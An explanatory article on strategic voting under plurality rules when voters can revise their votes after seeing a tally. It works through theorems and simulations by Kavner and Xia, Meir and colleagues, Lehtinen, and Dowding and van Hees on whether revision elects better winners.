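Majority preferences may not single out a best candidate. If three equal groups rank the candidates A B C, B C A and C A B, then two thirds of the voters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Whichever candidate wins, a majority would prefer the same other candidate.

Wilson also uses an egalitarian measure, the utility of the least satisfied voter. A and B tie on this measure because each is the last choice of many voters. C scores higher because nobody ranks C last.

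The measures do not always conflict. In the nine-voter election that Kavner and Xia use to illustrate the order of moves, each candidate is the first choice of three voters, while one voter ranks A second, three rank B second and five rank C second. Both possible final winners, B and C, are therefore at least as good as the truthful winner A on every rank-based scale, and a majority prefers each of them to A.

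### Better than the truthful winner, or the best available

Each measure of quality also needs a baseline. Comparing the final winner with the truthful winner isolates the effect of letting people revise their votes, while comparing it with the best available candidate shows how far the whole procedure, including the choice of plurality voting, falls short.

In the 100-voter election, how good B looks depends heavily on the baseline. B is four votes better than A by majority and one point worse by Borda, so the revision seems to have made little difference. But B is 30 votes worse than C by majority and 38 points worse by Borda.

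The truthful winner can be a low standard. Here it is A, the Condorcet loser, so either of the other candidates would beat it in a head-to-head majority vote. A process can therefore regularly elect someone better than the truthful winner and still regularly miss the best candidate. An observer who compares B only with C might make the opposite mistake and blame strategic voting for C's defeat, even though C also loses, in third place, when everyone votes truthfully.

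### When the race narrows to two

The improvement by majority in this example illustrates a general result. Let W be the truthful winner and R the truthful runner-up, and suppose that every voter ends up voting for whichever of the two they prefer. Then either W wins, or R wins and at least half the voters prefer R to W, because R needs at least half the votes to win and gets them only from voters who prefer R to W.

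The same reasoning shows that a Condorcet loser cannot win, because the final winner has won or tied at least one two-way contest. It also shows that a Condorcet winner who is one of the two leaders always wins. Conitzer and Walsh consider this likeness to a runoff as a possible defence of strategic voting, though voters may write off a popular candidate by mistake, as described earlier.

The argument requires everyone to choose between the leaders. Suppose instead that 19 of C's supporters rank A second and only six rank B second. If only the six move, B wins by 41–40–19, although 59 voters prefer A to B. In the basic model, one of the 19 would then move to A, but that can't happen if voting has closed, and it won't happen if the 19 aren't following the tally.

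Even when everyone does choose, the guarantee covers only the comparison between W and R. A compromise candidate who starts in third place or lower can still lose, however widely acceptable that candidate is. Suppose there are ten candidates and 100 voters. Two candidates have 15 first choices each, six have ten, one has nine, and the compromise candidate, C, has one. Everyone except C's supporter ranks C second. C would beat either leader by 85 votes to 15, but the two leaders are far enough ahead for the one-revision theorem to apply, and the voters settle on one of them.

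Once the field has narrowed, no single voter can bring the compromise candidate back. At 48–52–0 in the original example, the 65 voters who prefer C to B could elect C if they switched together.

### Is strategic voting wrong in itself?

So far the comparison has been between winners. Many theorists object to strategic voting for reasons unrelated to who wins, and think a good voting rule should discourage it. *In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees, 2006; final version 2008) defends strategic voting against two kinds of criticism.

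Some critics call strategic votes dishonest. When critics pointed out that voters could exploit the Borda count, its inventor, Jean-Charles de Borda, reportedly answered, "My scheme is only intended for honest men". Dowding and van Hees reply that people who vote for the best candidate they can hope to elect are not lying. In the 2000 American presidential election, some supporters of Ralph Nader voted for Al Gore because they wanted him to beat George W. Bush. They no more misrepresented their preferences than shoppers who buy beer because they cannot afford champagne.

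Dowding and van Hees call manipulation sincere when voters bring about a result by voting for the candidate they want to elect. They prove that every opportunity to manipulate can be used sincerely if and only if the voting rule is top-monotonic, meaning that a winner still wins after some voters move that candidate to the top of their ballots. Plurality voting has this property, since extra first places cannot make a winner lose. In the 100-voter election, six of the 17 voters who rank B second could together elect B by voting for B. This resembles the earlier result that voters lose nothing by limiting themselves to direct replies.

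The defence answers the charge of dishonesty well, at least for voters who are trying to elect the person they name. It does not address the other criticism, which concerns the effects on everyone else. In his 1973 doctoral thesis, Mark Satterthwaite listed five harms of strategic voting: it favours the skilled, wastes effort, tempts people to hide their preferences, makes politicians' voting records hard to interpret and leaves the result partly to chance.

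#### Unequal knowledge

The 100-voter election shows how the first of these harms can arise. If all of C's supporters follow the tally, B wins by 52 to 48. If four of the 17 who rank B second miss the tally and stay with C, the result is 48–48–4 and A wins the tie. All 52 voters who rank A last then lose because four of them were less well informed.

Such differences exist in real electorates, where they correlate with age, income and education. Eggers and Vivyan, in *Who votes more strategically?*, found that in recent British elections older voters were more strategic than younger ones, and richer voters more so than poorer ones. In Canada, better educated and richer voters tend to vote more strategically, according to research by Peter Loewen that the Munk School (2021) summarised in *A new study by Peter Loewen in the Journal of Politics*.

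Dowding and van Hees answer that the problem is unequal information, and that informing people would be a better remedy. They think the chance to vote strategically is good for democracy because it gives voters a reason to learn how the rule works and what their fellow citizens want. They also reject the complaint that supporters of a minor candidate get a second chance to influence the result, since a voter who moves from C to B still has only one vote.

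They are right about the second bite. Their point about information also has some force in repeated voting, where everybody can see the same running tally without paying for a poll or following the news. But an incentive to learn helps people with little time or schooling less than it helps others. British and American voters have had this incentive for generations, and the British evidence suggests it has not closed the gap.

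#### Hidden support and wasted effort

The final tally of 48–52–0 does not show C's 25 first choices, which is the loss of information that Conitzer and Walsh warn about. Dowding and van Hees discuss a related worry that legislators' strategic votes may disguise their opinions. They reply that constituents mainly need to know how their representatives voted, and can judge the reasons from speeches and other evidence. That may be good enough for a legislator with a public record, but it is less help to a minor candidate whose supporters have switched to the two leading candidates.

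Repeated voting offers a better answer, because the 25 first choices remain on record if the process begins truthfully and the organisers keep the first tally. No tally records that the other 75 voters rank C second, but truthful plurality voting would not have revealed that either.

Voters may also misrepresent their preferences. A's supporters would like C to look strong, since C's supporters would then have less reason to move to B. Dowding and van Hees point out that such deception is possible even with two candidates, when nobody can gain from a strategic vote. Bush's supporters could pretend to favour Gore so that Gore's real supporters think victory is certain and stay at home. Banning strategic voting, even if possible, would therefore not end the temptation to mislead.

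Conitzer and Walsh compare strategic voting to a tragedy of the commons, because all voters might be better off if nobody spent time on tactics, but each does better by spending some. Dowding and van Hees consider this too narrow a view of politics. They argue that people who find out what others want may discover that their own first choice is unattainable, look for allies and learn to compromise. That is plausible for a committee that talks between ballots. In an online poll, people see numbers but no reasons, so they learn little about each other, although they also spend little effort.

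Dowding and van Hees consider unpredictability perhaps the strongest of Satterthwaite's objections. They answer that the harder a result is to predict, the more reason voters have to inform themselves. This seems their weakest reply, because the winner in the nine-voter election depends on who happens to move first, which voters could not work out even from perfect knowledge of everyone's preferences. They do concede that manipulation may sometimes cause a great deal of inequality, inefficiency or randomness.

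### The case from welfare

Lehtinen (2008) argues in *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting* that strategic voting tends to produce better winners. The standard is the *utilitarian winner*, the candidate with the highest total utility, taking into account how strongly each voter feels. Rank-based utility, by contrast, treats all second choices alike.

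The 100-voter election illustrates the mechanism. Suppose each voter values their first choice at 1 and their last choice at 0, and C's supporters desert only if they value their second choice at more than one half.

| Value C's supporters give their second choice | Final tally | Winner | Total utility of A | Total utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 17 value B at 0.9, the 8 value A at 0.1 | 40–52–8 | B | 40.8 | 50.3 |
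| The 17 value B at 0.1, the 8 value A at 0.9 | 48–35–17 | A | 47.2 | 36.7 |

The rankings are the same in both cases, so truthful voting elects A both times. Strategic voting elects whichever of the two has the higher total, because voters who feel strongly about A versus B change their votes and the others don't. Lehtinen calls this counterbalancing. Candidates with broad appeal gain many strategic votes and lose few, while candidates with devoted supporters and many enemies do the opposite.

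Lehtinen tested the idea in simulations with 2,001 voters and three candidates, running 2,000 elections for each set of assumptions. Voters received noisy estimates of the candidates' support and voted for whoever offered the greatest expected benefit. Strategic voting significantly increased how often the utilitarian winner won. Truthful voting left much room for improvement when one candidate was an especially well-liked second choice. That candidate was practically always the utilitarian winner but won only about a third of the elections under truthful plurality voting.

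The gain depended on what voters knew. When their estimates reflected only first choices, some voters deserted a favourite they thought had no chance for a second choice they barely preferred to the worst candidate. Such moves reflect beliefs about the race and hardly reflect strength of preference, so they weaken the counterbalance. Lehtinen considers them unrealistic. Plurality voting did very well when voters also had information about how strongly others felt and refused to desert for a second choice they rated less than a fifth of the way from their worst candidate to their best. It did clearly less well when voters applied the same rule without that information, which a running tally does not provide.

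Lehtinen, in *Behavioral Heterogeneity Under Approval and Plurality Voting*, later addressed the objection that only some people vote strategically. When a random half of the electorate did so, the benefits were smaller but remained. When only voters with particular rankings did so, the utilitarian winner usually won less often than when everyone behaved alike, because the opposing strategic votes were missing. These simulations vary who is willing to vote strategically, but they do not cover differences in skill or information, which are central to the complaint about fairness.

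Another objection is that nobody can measure whether B matters more to one person than A does to another. In *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, Lehtinen (2015) replies that the comparison between truthful and strategic voting is still fair as long as both are judged by the same utilities. The principle of one person, one vote also suggests giving everyone roughly equal weight, with nobody's utility counting more than twice anybody else's. In the 2008 simulations, strategic voting was still beneficial when Lehtinen widened the utility scales of some groups of voters and narrowed those of others.

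This deals with the problem of measurement better than with the question of which standard to use. In the simulations, strategic voting typically made a Condorcet winner less likely to be elected, and Lehtinen argues that the utilitarian winner should prevail when the two differ. In the second row of the table, that means accepting A although 52 of the 100 voters prefer B. Anyone who thinks a majority should decide, however mild its preference, will count that result as a failure.

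The evidence on utility is also mixed. Wilson agrees that the effects of strategic voting matter more than how easy it is to vote strategically, and finds the replies to Satterthwaite convincing. But in Wilson's early simulations of small elections under plurality and three other rules, every kind of strategic behaviour examined lowered average utility at least slightly compared with truthful voting.

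Lehtinen's simulated elections were also unusually close, with each candidate the favourite of about a third of the voters. Because the estimates were noisy, different voters could see different candidates as hopeless, so a popular compromise candidate could gain votes from both sides. In the 100-voter election, everyone sees the same tally, with C ten votes behind B, so the supporters of A and B have no reason to move to C, and all the strategic votes move away from C.

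## Proved comparisons with the truthful winner

Game theorists often measure the harm from self-interested behaviour by the *price of anarchy*, the ratio of the best outcome's quality to the worst equilibrium's. For plurality voting this ratio has no upper bound, because a unanimous vote for a candidate whom everyone ranks last is an equilibrium. Brânzei and colleagues therefore considered only the equilibria that voters can reach by best replies when they start from truthful votes.

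The *dynamic price of anarchy* compares the quality of the truthful winner with that of the worst final winner voters can reach, under the preferences that make the comparison worst. It can be a ratio, the truthful winner's quality divided by the final winner's, or a difference, the truthful winner's quality minus the final winner's. A ratio of 1 or a difference of 0 means the two winners are equally good. With some measures of quality the difference can be negative, which means the final winner is better.

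### At most one first choice

Brânzei and colleagues measured quality by the number of voters who rank a candidate first. They proved that under plurality voting with exact tallies and a fixed tie-breaking rule, the final winner has at most one fewer first-choice supporter than the truthful winner.

The result follows because the set of potential winners never gains a member. At the truthful start, each candidate's tally equals their number of first choices, so every potential winner is at most one first choice behind the truthful winner. Every later winner was in the set at the start, so this limit holds throughout the process, even if the organisers stop it early.

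A loss of one can occur. Suppose the truthful tally for A, B and C is 2–3–1, ties go to A, and C's only supporter prefers A to B. This voter moves to A, the tally becomes 3–3–0, and A wins even though it is the first choice of two voters and B is the first choice of three.

As a ratio, the loss soon becomes negligible as the number of voters grows, because with *n* voters and *m* candidates the truthful winner has at least *n*/*m* votes. With 100 voters and three candidates, the truthful winner has at least 34 votes, so the ratio is at most 34/33, or about 1.03. Brânzei and colleagues judge each rule by its own scores, and by that measure the veto rule and the Borda count do worse. With four or more candidates, the worst ratio grows at least in proportion to the number of candidates under veto and to the number of voters under Borda.

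The guarantee for plurality depends on voters knowing the exact tally. If they start truthfully and follow local dominance with a common doubt of *r* votes, the same argument applies to possible winners, and the final winner may have up to *r* + 1 fewer first choices than the truthful winner. The gap can be larger when voters have trembling-hand beliefs. If the truthful tally for A, B and C is 48–29–23 and all of C's supporters rank B second, they move to B, who wins by 52 to 48 with 19 fewer first choices than A.

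### A large loss that first choices do not show

Brânzei and colleagues called their use of scores perhaps the most debatable part of their model. They defended a candidate's score as the best available indicator of quality, but acknowledged that one could instead add up the benefits voters would get from the winner. Kavner and Xia did this in *Strategic Behavior is Bliss*, using rank-based utility. The following election, with 29 voters and ties going to A, shows how much the choice of measure can change the result.

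| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | C | B |
| 10 | B | A | C |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 5 | C | B | A |

The truthful tally is 10–10–9 and A wins. C is not a potential winner, since a tenth vote would create a three-way tie that A wins. One of the five voters who rank the candidates C, B, A moves to B, making the tally 10–11–8. One of the four who rank them C, A, B then moves to A, making it 11–11–7 and putting A back in the lead. C's supporters continue to alternate until none are left. After nine moves the tally is 14–15–0 and B wins.

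A and B have ten first choices each, so replacing A with B as the winner makes no difference by that measure. But the Borda scores are 34 for A, 28 for C and 25 for B, so the final winner has the lowest score of the three candidates.

Yet 15 of the 29 voters prefer B to A. When B replaces A, the winner moves up one place in each of their rankings, for a total gain of 15 points. The other 14 voters lose 24 points: four lose one each, and A's ten original supporters lose two each because the winner goes from their first choice to their last. The net loss is nine points. Majority preference gives no clear guide here because it is cyclic: B beats A by 15 to 14, A beats C by 20 to 9, and C beats B by 19 to 10.

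The loss grows with the number of voters. If the groups have 100, 100, 49 and 50 voters instead of 10, 10, 4 and 5, the final winner is worth 99 points less than the truthful winner. In elections of this pattern, the loss is (*n* − 2)/3 points, or about a third of a point per voter.

Kavner and Xia proved a general version for *n* voters and *m* candidates, where *m* is three or more. Let *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*ₘ be the value of a first, second and last choice. If *n* is greater than 2*m*, the worst possible loss is at least (*u*₂ − *u*ₘ)(*n*/*m* − 2) and at most *nu*₁, the total if everyone gets their first choice. The worst loss therefore grows in proportion to the number of voters if a second choice is worth more than a last choice. If second choices are worth no more than last choices, only first choices count, and the loss is again at most that of a single first choice.

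The result looks less alarming as a ratio, which is 34/25, or 1.36, in the 29-voter election and approaches 1.4 in larger elections of the same pattern. The final winner always has at least *n*/*m* − 1 first choices, so its total is at least *u*₁(*n*/*m* − 1), while the truthful winner's total is at most *nu*₁. In any large election, the ratio can therefore be at most slightly more than the number of candidates. This guarantee is weak, but it rules out the very poor winners that an unrestricted equilibrium allows.

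### The average under impartial culture

The worst case requires a near-tie and a particular pattern of second choices. To find out what happens on average, Kavner and Xia assumed *impartial culture*, under which each voter's ranking is drawn independently and all rankings are equally likely. For each possible set of preferences, they took the truthful winner's total utility minus that of the worst final winner the voters can reach, then averaged the differences.

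On average, letting voters revise their votes provably gives the electorate a better outcome than the truthful winner does. In large electorates, the expected gain for the electorate as a whole stays above some positive constant if a second choice is worth more than a last choice. The proof sorts elections by the number of potential winners in the initial truthful vote.

If there is only one, nobody can change the result and the difference is zero. This is by far the most common case in a large electorate.

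If there are two, say A and B, the process elects whichever of them the majority prefers, as in any two-way race. The 29-voter election shows that the majority's choice may still be worse on the Borda scale. Under impartial culture, however, the preferences of A's and B's supporters favour neither candidate on average, because A and B have almost equally many first choices and each candidate's supporters are as likely to rank the other second as last.

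C's supporters decide which of A and B has the majority, and each is equally likely to prefer either. If B replaces A, more of them must rank B second and A last than the other way round, and each extra such voter adds one point to B's Borda advantage. About *n*/3 voters support C, so their split is like *n*/3 coin tosses, where the gap between heads and tails is typically of order √*n*. The gain when the winner changes is therefore also of order √*n*.

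The probability of a near-tie between two candidates is of order 1/√*n*. Multiplying it by a gain of order √*n* gives a constant.

The remaining elections, with three or more potential winners, could cancel this gain, but they are too rare. Three-way near-ties have a probability of order 1/*n*. Kavner and Xia show that the loss in these elections almost never exceeds *n*^0.6, so their contribution to the average tends to zero as *n* grows. Near-ties among four or more candidates have a probability of order 1/*n*^1.5 at most. Even if each caused a loss proportional to *n*, their contribution would also tend to zero.

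The constant is small. For three candidates and the Borda scale, following these steps with exact probabilities gives an expected total gain across the whole electorate that approaches 3/(2√2π), or about 0.34 points.

| | 1,000 voters | 1,000,000 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a near-tie between two candidates | about 4.6% | about 0.15% |
| Chance that revision changes the winner | about 2.3% | about 0.07% |
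| Average gain when the winner changes | about 15 points | about 460 points |
| Expected gain for all voters together | about 0.34 points | about 0.34 points |
| Expected gain per voter | 0.00034 points | 0.00000034 points |

Even when the winner of the larger election changes, the average gain is less than a two-thousandth of a point per voter. The title of Kavner and Xia's paper therefore overstates the benefit for large electorates. The theorem establishes that, under these assumptions, revision is not harmful on average, although the worst case might have suggested that it would be. But it gives a large electorate almost no practical reason to hold repeated votes.

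### What is wrong with impartial culture

Kavner and Xia (2024), in *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting*, acknowledge that researchers widely regard impartial culture as implausible but useful as a benchmark. They cite critics including Ilia Tsetlin, Michel Regenwetter and Bernard Grofman, who argued in 2003 that impartial culture maximises the probability of majority cycles like the one in the 29-voter election.

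The main problem for repeated voting is that all candidates are equally popular on average, which makes near-ties much more common than if one candidate were ahead. Suppose each of 10,000 voters independently favours A with probability 40 per cent, B with 35 per cent and C with 25 per cent. The probability that A and B are close enough for one vote to matter is less than one in a billion.

Kavner and Xia prove that if voters draw their rankings independently from the same distribution, and one candidate is more likely than any other to be a voter's favourite, the expected effect of revision, whether a gain or a loss, falls exponentially as the electorate grows. So with exact tallies, revision has an appreciable average effect in a large electorate only when two or more candidates are tied, or very nearly tied, as the most likely favourite.

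Impartial culture also assumes that A's supporters are as likely to rank B second as last. In practice, supporters of one candidate often share a view of the others. The 2024 paper examines this case.

### When the average changes from gain to loss

Kavner and Xia consider three candidates and a family of distributions with a single adjustable number, *p*.

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | *p* |
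| B, C, A | *p* |
| C, B, A | ½ − *p* |
| C, A, B | ½ − *p* |

The other two rankings never occur, and *p* lies between one third and one half. A and B are therefore equally likely to be a voter's favourite, C is less likely, and C's supporters are equally likely to rank A or B second. A's supporters all rank B second, while B's supporters all rank A last. This is the pattern of the 29-voter election with A and B exchanged, so B is now the more widely acceptable candidate, though ties still go to A.

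The theorem shows that if the number of voters *n* is large and even, revision produces an expected gain when *p* is below 0.4 and an expected loss when *p* is above 0.4. Summed over all voters, both are of constant size. When *p* is 0.4, the expected effect shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*n*. If *n* is large and odd, revision always produces an expected gain.

An example with 100 voters and *p* = 0.45 shows where this odd result comes from. Suppose first that 45 voters rank the candidates A, B, C, another 45 rank them B, C, A, and ten support C. A ties with B in the truthful vote and wins the tie-break. If six of C's ten supporters prefer B to A and the other four prefer A to B, they switch alternately to B and A until the tally is 49–50–1. B then wins, and C's last supporter has no reason to move because she prefers B to A. B has 141 Borda points and A has 94, so revision raises the winner's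 Borda score by 47.

Suppose A has 44 supporters, B has 45 and C has 11. B wins the truthful vote. If six of C's supporters prefer A to B, the final tally is 50–50–0 and A wins the tie. B scores 139 points and A scores 94, so revision lowers the winner's score by 45 points.

Exact ties and one-vote leads for B are almost equally likely overall, and in either case a change of winner moves the total by nearly half a point per voter. The gains from replacing A with B therefore nearly cancel the losses from replacing B with A. Each alone would contribute an amount of order √*n* to the average, but their difference is only a constant, whose sign depends on two smaller effects.

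One reason the average moves towards a loss is that C's supporters can divide equally between A and B. Ten supporters do so with a probability of about 25 per cent, in which case A remains the winner and the electorate misses the large gain from electing B. Eleven supporters cannot divide equally. As a result, when A and B are tied and C has ten supporters, B replaces A in only about 38 per cent of cases, whereas when B leads A by one vote and C has eleven supporters, A replaces B in 50 per cent.

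The other effect comes from the preferences of C's supporters. A new candidate replaces the truthful winner because more of C's supporters prefer the new candidate. These preferences raised the gain in the first example from 45 points to 47 and reduced the loss in the second from 46 points to 45. They push the average towards a gain, just as under impartial culture.

The threshold comes from comparing the two effects. Let *t* be the probability that C's supporters divide equally when their number is even. B then replaces A in a fraction (1 − *t*)/2 of exact ties, rather than half. B is about *pn* points better than A, so the missed replacements lose *tpn*/2 points on average.

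The other effect can be estimated by comparison with coin tosses. In an even number of tosses, the average gap between heads and tails equals the number of tosses times the probability of an equal split. Ten tosses have an average gap of 2.46 and a 24.6 per cent chance of splitting equally. C has about (1 − 2*p*)*n* supporters, so the average gap among them between those who prefer A and those who prefer B is about *t*(1 − 2*p*)*n*. For exact ties and one-vote leads, half of this average gap counts as a gain in each case, since the winner changes only when the gap favours the challenger.

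The expected effect is therefore a loss when *p*/2 > 1 − 2*p*, that is, when *p* > 0.4. At *p* = 0.45, *p*/2 is 0.225 and 1 − 2*p* is 0.1. At *p* = 0.35, they are 0.175 and 0.3. The threshold is the same on every rank-based scale that values a second choice above a last choice, because both effects are proportional to the difference between those two values.

(The March 2024 version of the paper contains a slip at this point. A lemma in the proof gives the two signs the wrong way round, which contradicts the theorem. The lemma adds up an expression that falls as the number of C's supporters rises, but its proof treats the expression as rising. Once corrected, the lemma agrees with the theorem and with the calculation above.)

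With an odd number of voters, C's supporters can divide equally only when B leads by one vote. B then remains the winner, and the electorate avoids a large loss. Both effects now favour revision, so there is no threshold.

The expected loss therefore depends on the tie-breaking rule and on whether the number of voters is odd or even. If ties went to B instead of A, the loss would appear in odd electorates instead of even ones. If the number of voters is as likely to be odd as even, the effect of equal splits cancels out and revision helps on average for every *p* in the family. At *p* = 0.45, the expected loss is about 0.13 Borda points in large even electorates, and the expected gain is about 0.34 points in large odd ones. The theorem shows that the improvement found under impartial culture is not universal, but 0.4 is of little practical use as a threshold for expecting a loss.

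Kavner and Xia suggest testing their theory by giving participants preferences with *p* above or below 0.4, but the average effect would be very hard to detect. In a group of 100 with *p* = 0.45, revision changes the winner in about 4 per cent of elections, usually with a gain or loss of more than 40 points. Detecting an average loss of about 0.14 points amid such swings would take more than ten thousand elections.

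### How far the theorems reach

The 2024 theorem covers only three candidates, and Kavner and Xia expect extending it to four or more to be the hardest next step. Their family of distributions is also narrow. It requires A and B to be exactly equally popular, excludes two of the six rankings, and requires C's supporters to be equally likely to prefer A or B.

The last requirement matters more than the threshold at 0.4. Suppose *p* is still 0.45, but 7 per cent of voters rank the candidates C, A, B and only 3 per cent rank them C, B, A. In a large electorate, more of C's supporters will almost certainly prefer A to B. If A wins the truthful vote, it stays the winner. If B wins by one vote, A takes over, and the winner's Borda score falls by about 0.41*n* points. Large gains no longer offset these losses, so the expected loss grows in proportion to √*n*, reaching about 17 points for 10,000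 voters. If C's supporters lean towards B instead, the expected effect is a gain of about 21 points.

Even these larger effects are tiny per voter, at roughly 0.002 points in an electorate of 10,000. More generally, the average effect per voter, whether positive or negative, shrinks to zero as the electorate grows if voters' rankings are drawn independently from one fixed distribution in which every candidate has some chance of being a favourite. This is because a near-tie has a probability of order 1/√*n* at most, and a change of winner can add or remove only a fixed amount per voter. The effect may still matter in a small committee, where near-ties are common, but these theorems describe large electorates and do not give reliable figures for a group of nine.

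Both papers measure the process by the worst final winner that any order of moves can produce. A gain under this measure therefore holds for every order of moves. The measure could exaggerate a loss, but probably not by much in large electorates, because the order matters only when there are at least three potential winners, and such elections contribute almost nothing to the averages.

The assumption of exact tallies is more restrictive, because it confines all the effects to near-ties. In the earlier 100-voter election with a truthful tally of 40–35–25, no single voter can change the winner, so the effect of revision is zero under these theorems. Voters who doubt the tally still desert C and elect B. When they behave this way, revision can change the winner in elections that are not close to a tie, so neither the factor of 1/√*n* that keeps the average effect small nor the limit of one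 first choice applies.

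## What simulations and experiments with people show

Voters who follow local dominance eventually stop changing their votes if they start truthfully and all doubt the tally to the same degree, but nothing guarantees a good winner. Meir and colleagues tested this with simulations in the paper that introduced the rule. They drew voters' rankings from six kinds of distribution and varied the number of voters and candidates, which gave 108 combinations. They generated 200 elections for each combination and ran each election 100 times, because the order of moves can affect the result.

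The distributions differ in how voters' preferences are related. Under impartial culture, they are unrelated. With single-peaked preferences, the candidates stand on a line, say from left to right, and each voter likes candidates less the further they are to either side of the voter's favourite. Two urn models make some rankings much more common than others, as if voters copied one another. Under the Plackett–Luce distribution, the candidates have a true order of quality, which each voter perceives with errors. The riffle distribution ranks two groups of candidates separately and then shuffles the two rankings together.

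### Strategic voting rises and then falls with doubt

In all 108 combinations that Meir and colleagues tested, strategic voting first increased and then decreased as they raised the voters' doubt *r*. The 45–40–15 election follows the same pattern, because C's supporters leave C only when their doubt is moderate.

Strategic voting peaked at a higher level of doubt in larger electorates. With ten voters, the peak was typically at zero doubt, because in a small group a little doubt is enough to make every candidate look viable. Suppose that A, B and C have 3, 3 and 4 votes, and ties are broken alphabetically. A supporter of B who prefers A to C and trusts the tally moves to A, who then wins 4–2–4 on the tie-break. If the same voter allows for even one change in the other votes, B could win too, so the voter stays with B.

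The number of candidates affected how much strategic voting took place, but not the level of uncertainty at which it peaked. Other details mattered little when voters started by voting truthfully. Voters typically settled faster when groups changed their votes simultaneously, but the final winner was nearly always the same. A preference for voting honestly or for abstaining changed how the votes were spread but had little effect on the other results.

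### Better winners, with some exceptions

Winners generally improved as strategic voting increased, and they were best when strategic voting was at or very near its peak. Meir and colleagues measured the winner's total Borda utility, how often the Condorcet winner won when there was one, and how often the result matched that of the Borda count or the Copeland rule, which elects the candidate with the best record in two-way contests. For the Plackett–Luce elections, they also checked the winner's place in the true order of quality.

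The improvement depends on how the winner is judged. Strategic voting typically did not bring the result closer to that of the maximin rule, which elects the candidate whose worst result in a two-way contest is least bad. In the urn models, it did not generally make the Borda count winner more likely to win.

Near the peak, more than three quarters of the voters ended up supporting just two candidates, and in some distributions all of them did. This matches Duverger's law, but the complete disappearance of other candidates depends on everyone having the same level of doubt. When Meir and colleagues instead gave each voter a random level of doubt between zero and the average number of votes per candidate, the top two candidates received about as many votes as before, but far fewer elections ended with votes for only two. Some voters with very high or very low doubt stayed with other candidates,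 as some voters do in real elections.

The theorem about truthful starts does not cover such mixed electorates, yet all the simulations settled. The winners were about as good as at the peak when all voters had equal doubt, except in the Plackett–Luce elections, where they ranked lower in the true order of quality. Mixed doubt is the more realistic assumption, and it avoids the need to choose a value of *r* that happens to suit the election.

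Meir and colleagues also ran simulations that started from random votes. As with truthful starts, every run settled and the winners improved. When voters' doubt was near the level that produced the most strategic voting from truthful starts, 75 to 85 per cent of the random starts for a given set of preferences led to the same winner. Without strategic voting, each of four candidates would win from about a quarter of the random starts.

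That consistency is encouraging, but voters might still desert a popular candidate whom everyone expects to lose. Random initial votes give all the candidates roughly equal support, so no candidate looks hopeless at the start. A test for such desertion would have to start with few votes for a candidate whom many voters rank first.

The simulations also used real preferences. In three sets of German pre-election poll data, each with 100 voters and three candidates, nearly all of the third candidate's supporters moved to one of the leaders. The winner stayed the same in two sets. In the other, the Condorcet winner replaced the truthful winner at every level of doubt from 1 to 30. Another 225 sets of complete rankings, from the public collection PrefLib, mostly had a clear winner, so few or no voters had a reason to move. In the few cases where the winner changed, the new winner was usually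 the Condorcet winner. These results are consistent with those from the artificial elections, but they include few cases in which revision mattered.

### How large the gain is

Kavner and Xia checked their theorem about average welfare with a simulation in which voters knew the exact tally. They used four candidates and electorates of 100 to 1,000 voters, drew 10 million elections of each size under impartial culture, and compared the truthful winner with the worst final winner on the Borda scale. As the theorem predicts, revision helped on average. Most of the gain came from near-ties between two candidates, but the average gain stayed close to zero because in many elections nobody could change the result.

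The gain is larger when voters desert a trailing candidate without waiting for a near-tie. Suppose there are three candidates, all rankings are equally likely, A leads B by *G* votes in the truthful tally, and C is third. Let *D* be the number of C's supporters who prefer B to A minus the number who prefer A to B. If all of C's supporters vote for whichever of A and B they prefer, B wins when *D* is greater than *G*. On the Borda scale, changing the winner from A to B gives C's supporters *D* points in total. Each of B's supporters gains one or two points, and each of A's loses one or two. Since A has *G* more supporters than B, these two groups together lose 1.5*G* points on average.

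The change of winner is therefore worth about *D* − 1.5*G* points. This can be a loss, because B needs only *D* > *G* to win. But the average over all possible values of *G* and *D* is a gain of about 0.06√*n* points for *n* voters. In a large electorate, voters with trembling-hand beliefs nearly always behave this way.

| | 1,000 voters | 1,000,000 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Winner changes, exact tallies | about 2.3% | about 0.07% |
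| Winner changes, everyone chooses between the leaders | about 24% | about 24% |
| Average total gain, exact tallies | about 0.34 points | about 0.34 points |
| Average total gain, everyone chooses between the leaders | about 1.9 points | about 61 points |

This helps explain why Meir and colleagues found the best winners where strategic voting was most common. Near-ties become rare as the electorate grows, but wholesale desertion changes the winner in about a quarter of large elections, regardless of their exact size. The benefit is still small, averaging about 0.002 points per voter in an electorate of 1,000, on a scale where moving up one place in the ranking is worth one point.

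### Voters who see only their neighbours

Repeated voting can improve the outcome even without a public tally. Kavner and Xia describe a 2016 study in which Alan Tsang and Kate Larson simulated voters on a social network. Each voter saw only their neighbours' votes and used them to estimate the state of the race. With single-peaked preferences, repeated voting raised total utility.

Tsang and Larson also showed that the effect depends on how strongly connected voters' preferences are correlated. This is plausible, because a supporter of C whose friends all support C may overestimate C's chances and keep voting for C, while a more isolated supporter switches to another candidate. Voters then differ in their information as well as their doubt, and an organiser cannot correct them all by publishing a better poll of their neighbours.

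### Voting rules with a better starting point

Revision tends to help partly because plurality voting leaves plenty of room for improvement. In *Convergence and Quality of Iterative Voting Under Non-Scoring Rules*, Koolyk, Strangway and colleagues simulated revision under six other rules, all using complete rankings. Their elections had ten voters and four candidates, with either impartial-culture or single-peaked preferences. For each combination of rule, distribution and voting behaviour, they drew 1,000 elections and ran each in up to 100 different orders.

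About 78 per cent of the truthful profiles were already stable, so the comparisons of winner quality cover only elections in which somebody changed their vote. Under the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, these changes clearly raised the winner's Borda score. Under maximin, they lowered the score more often than they raised it. Under Copeland, the score usually stayed the same.

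Koolyk and colleagues attribute the contrast to the quality of the truthful winner. When voters are truthful, Maximin and Copeland elect the Condorcet winner if there is one. That candidate usually has a high Borda score, so a change of winner is more likely to lower the score. Under plurality, the truthful winner can be a Condorcet loser. An improvement under plurality is therefore weak evidence that strategic voting is good in general.

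The simulations also suggest that cycles are rare, even though they are possible. Koolyk and colleagues proved that best replies can cycle under all six rules, but found no cycles in millions of runs. Fewer than 6,000 runs were still going after 10,000 moves, and some of these may have been cycles.

Kavner and Xia also report on 2013 simulations of plurality voting by Umberto Grandi and colleagues, in which voters could make only restricted kinds of strategic move. The winner's total Borda utility rose, both when voters' preferences were independent and when they were correlated.

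### Equilibria that truthful voters do not reach

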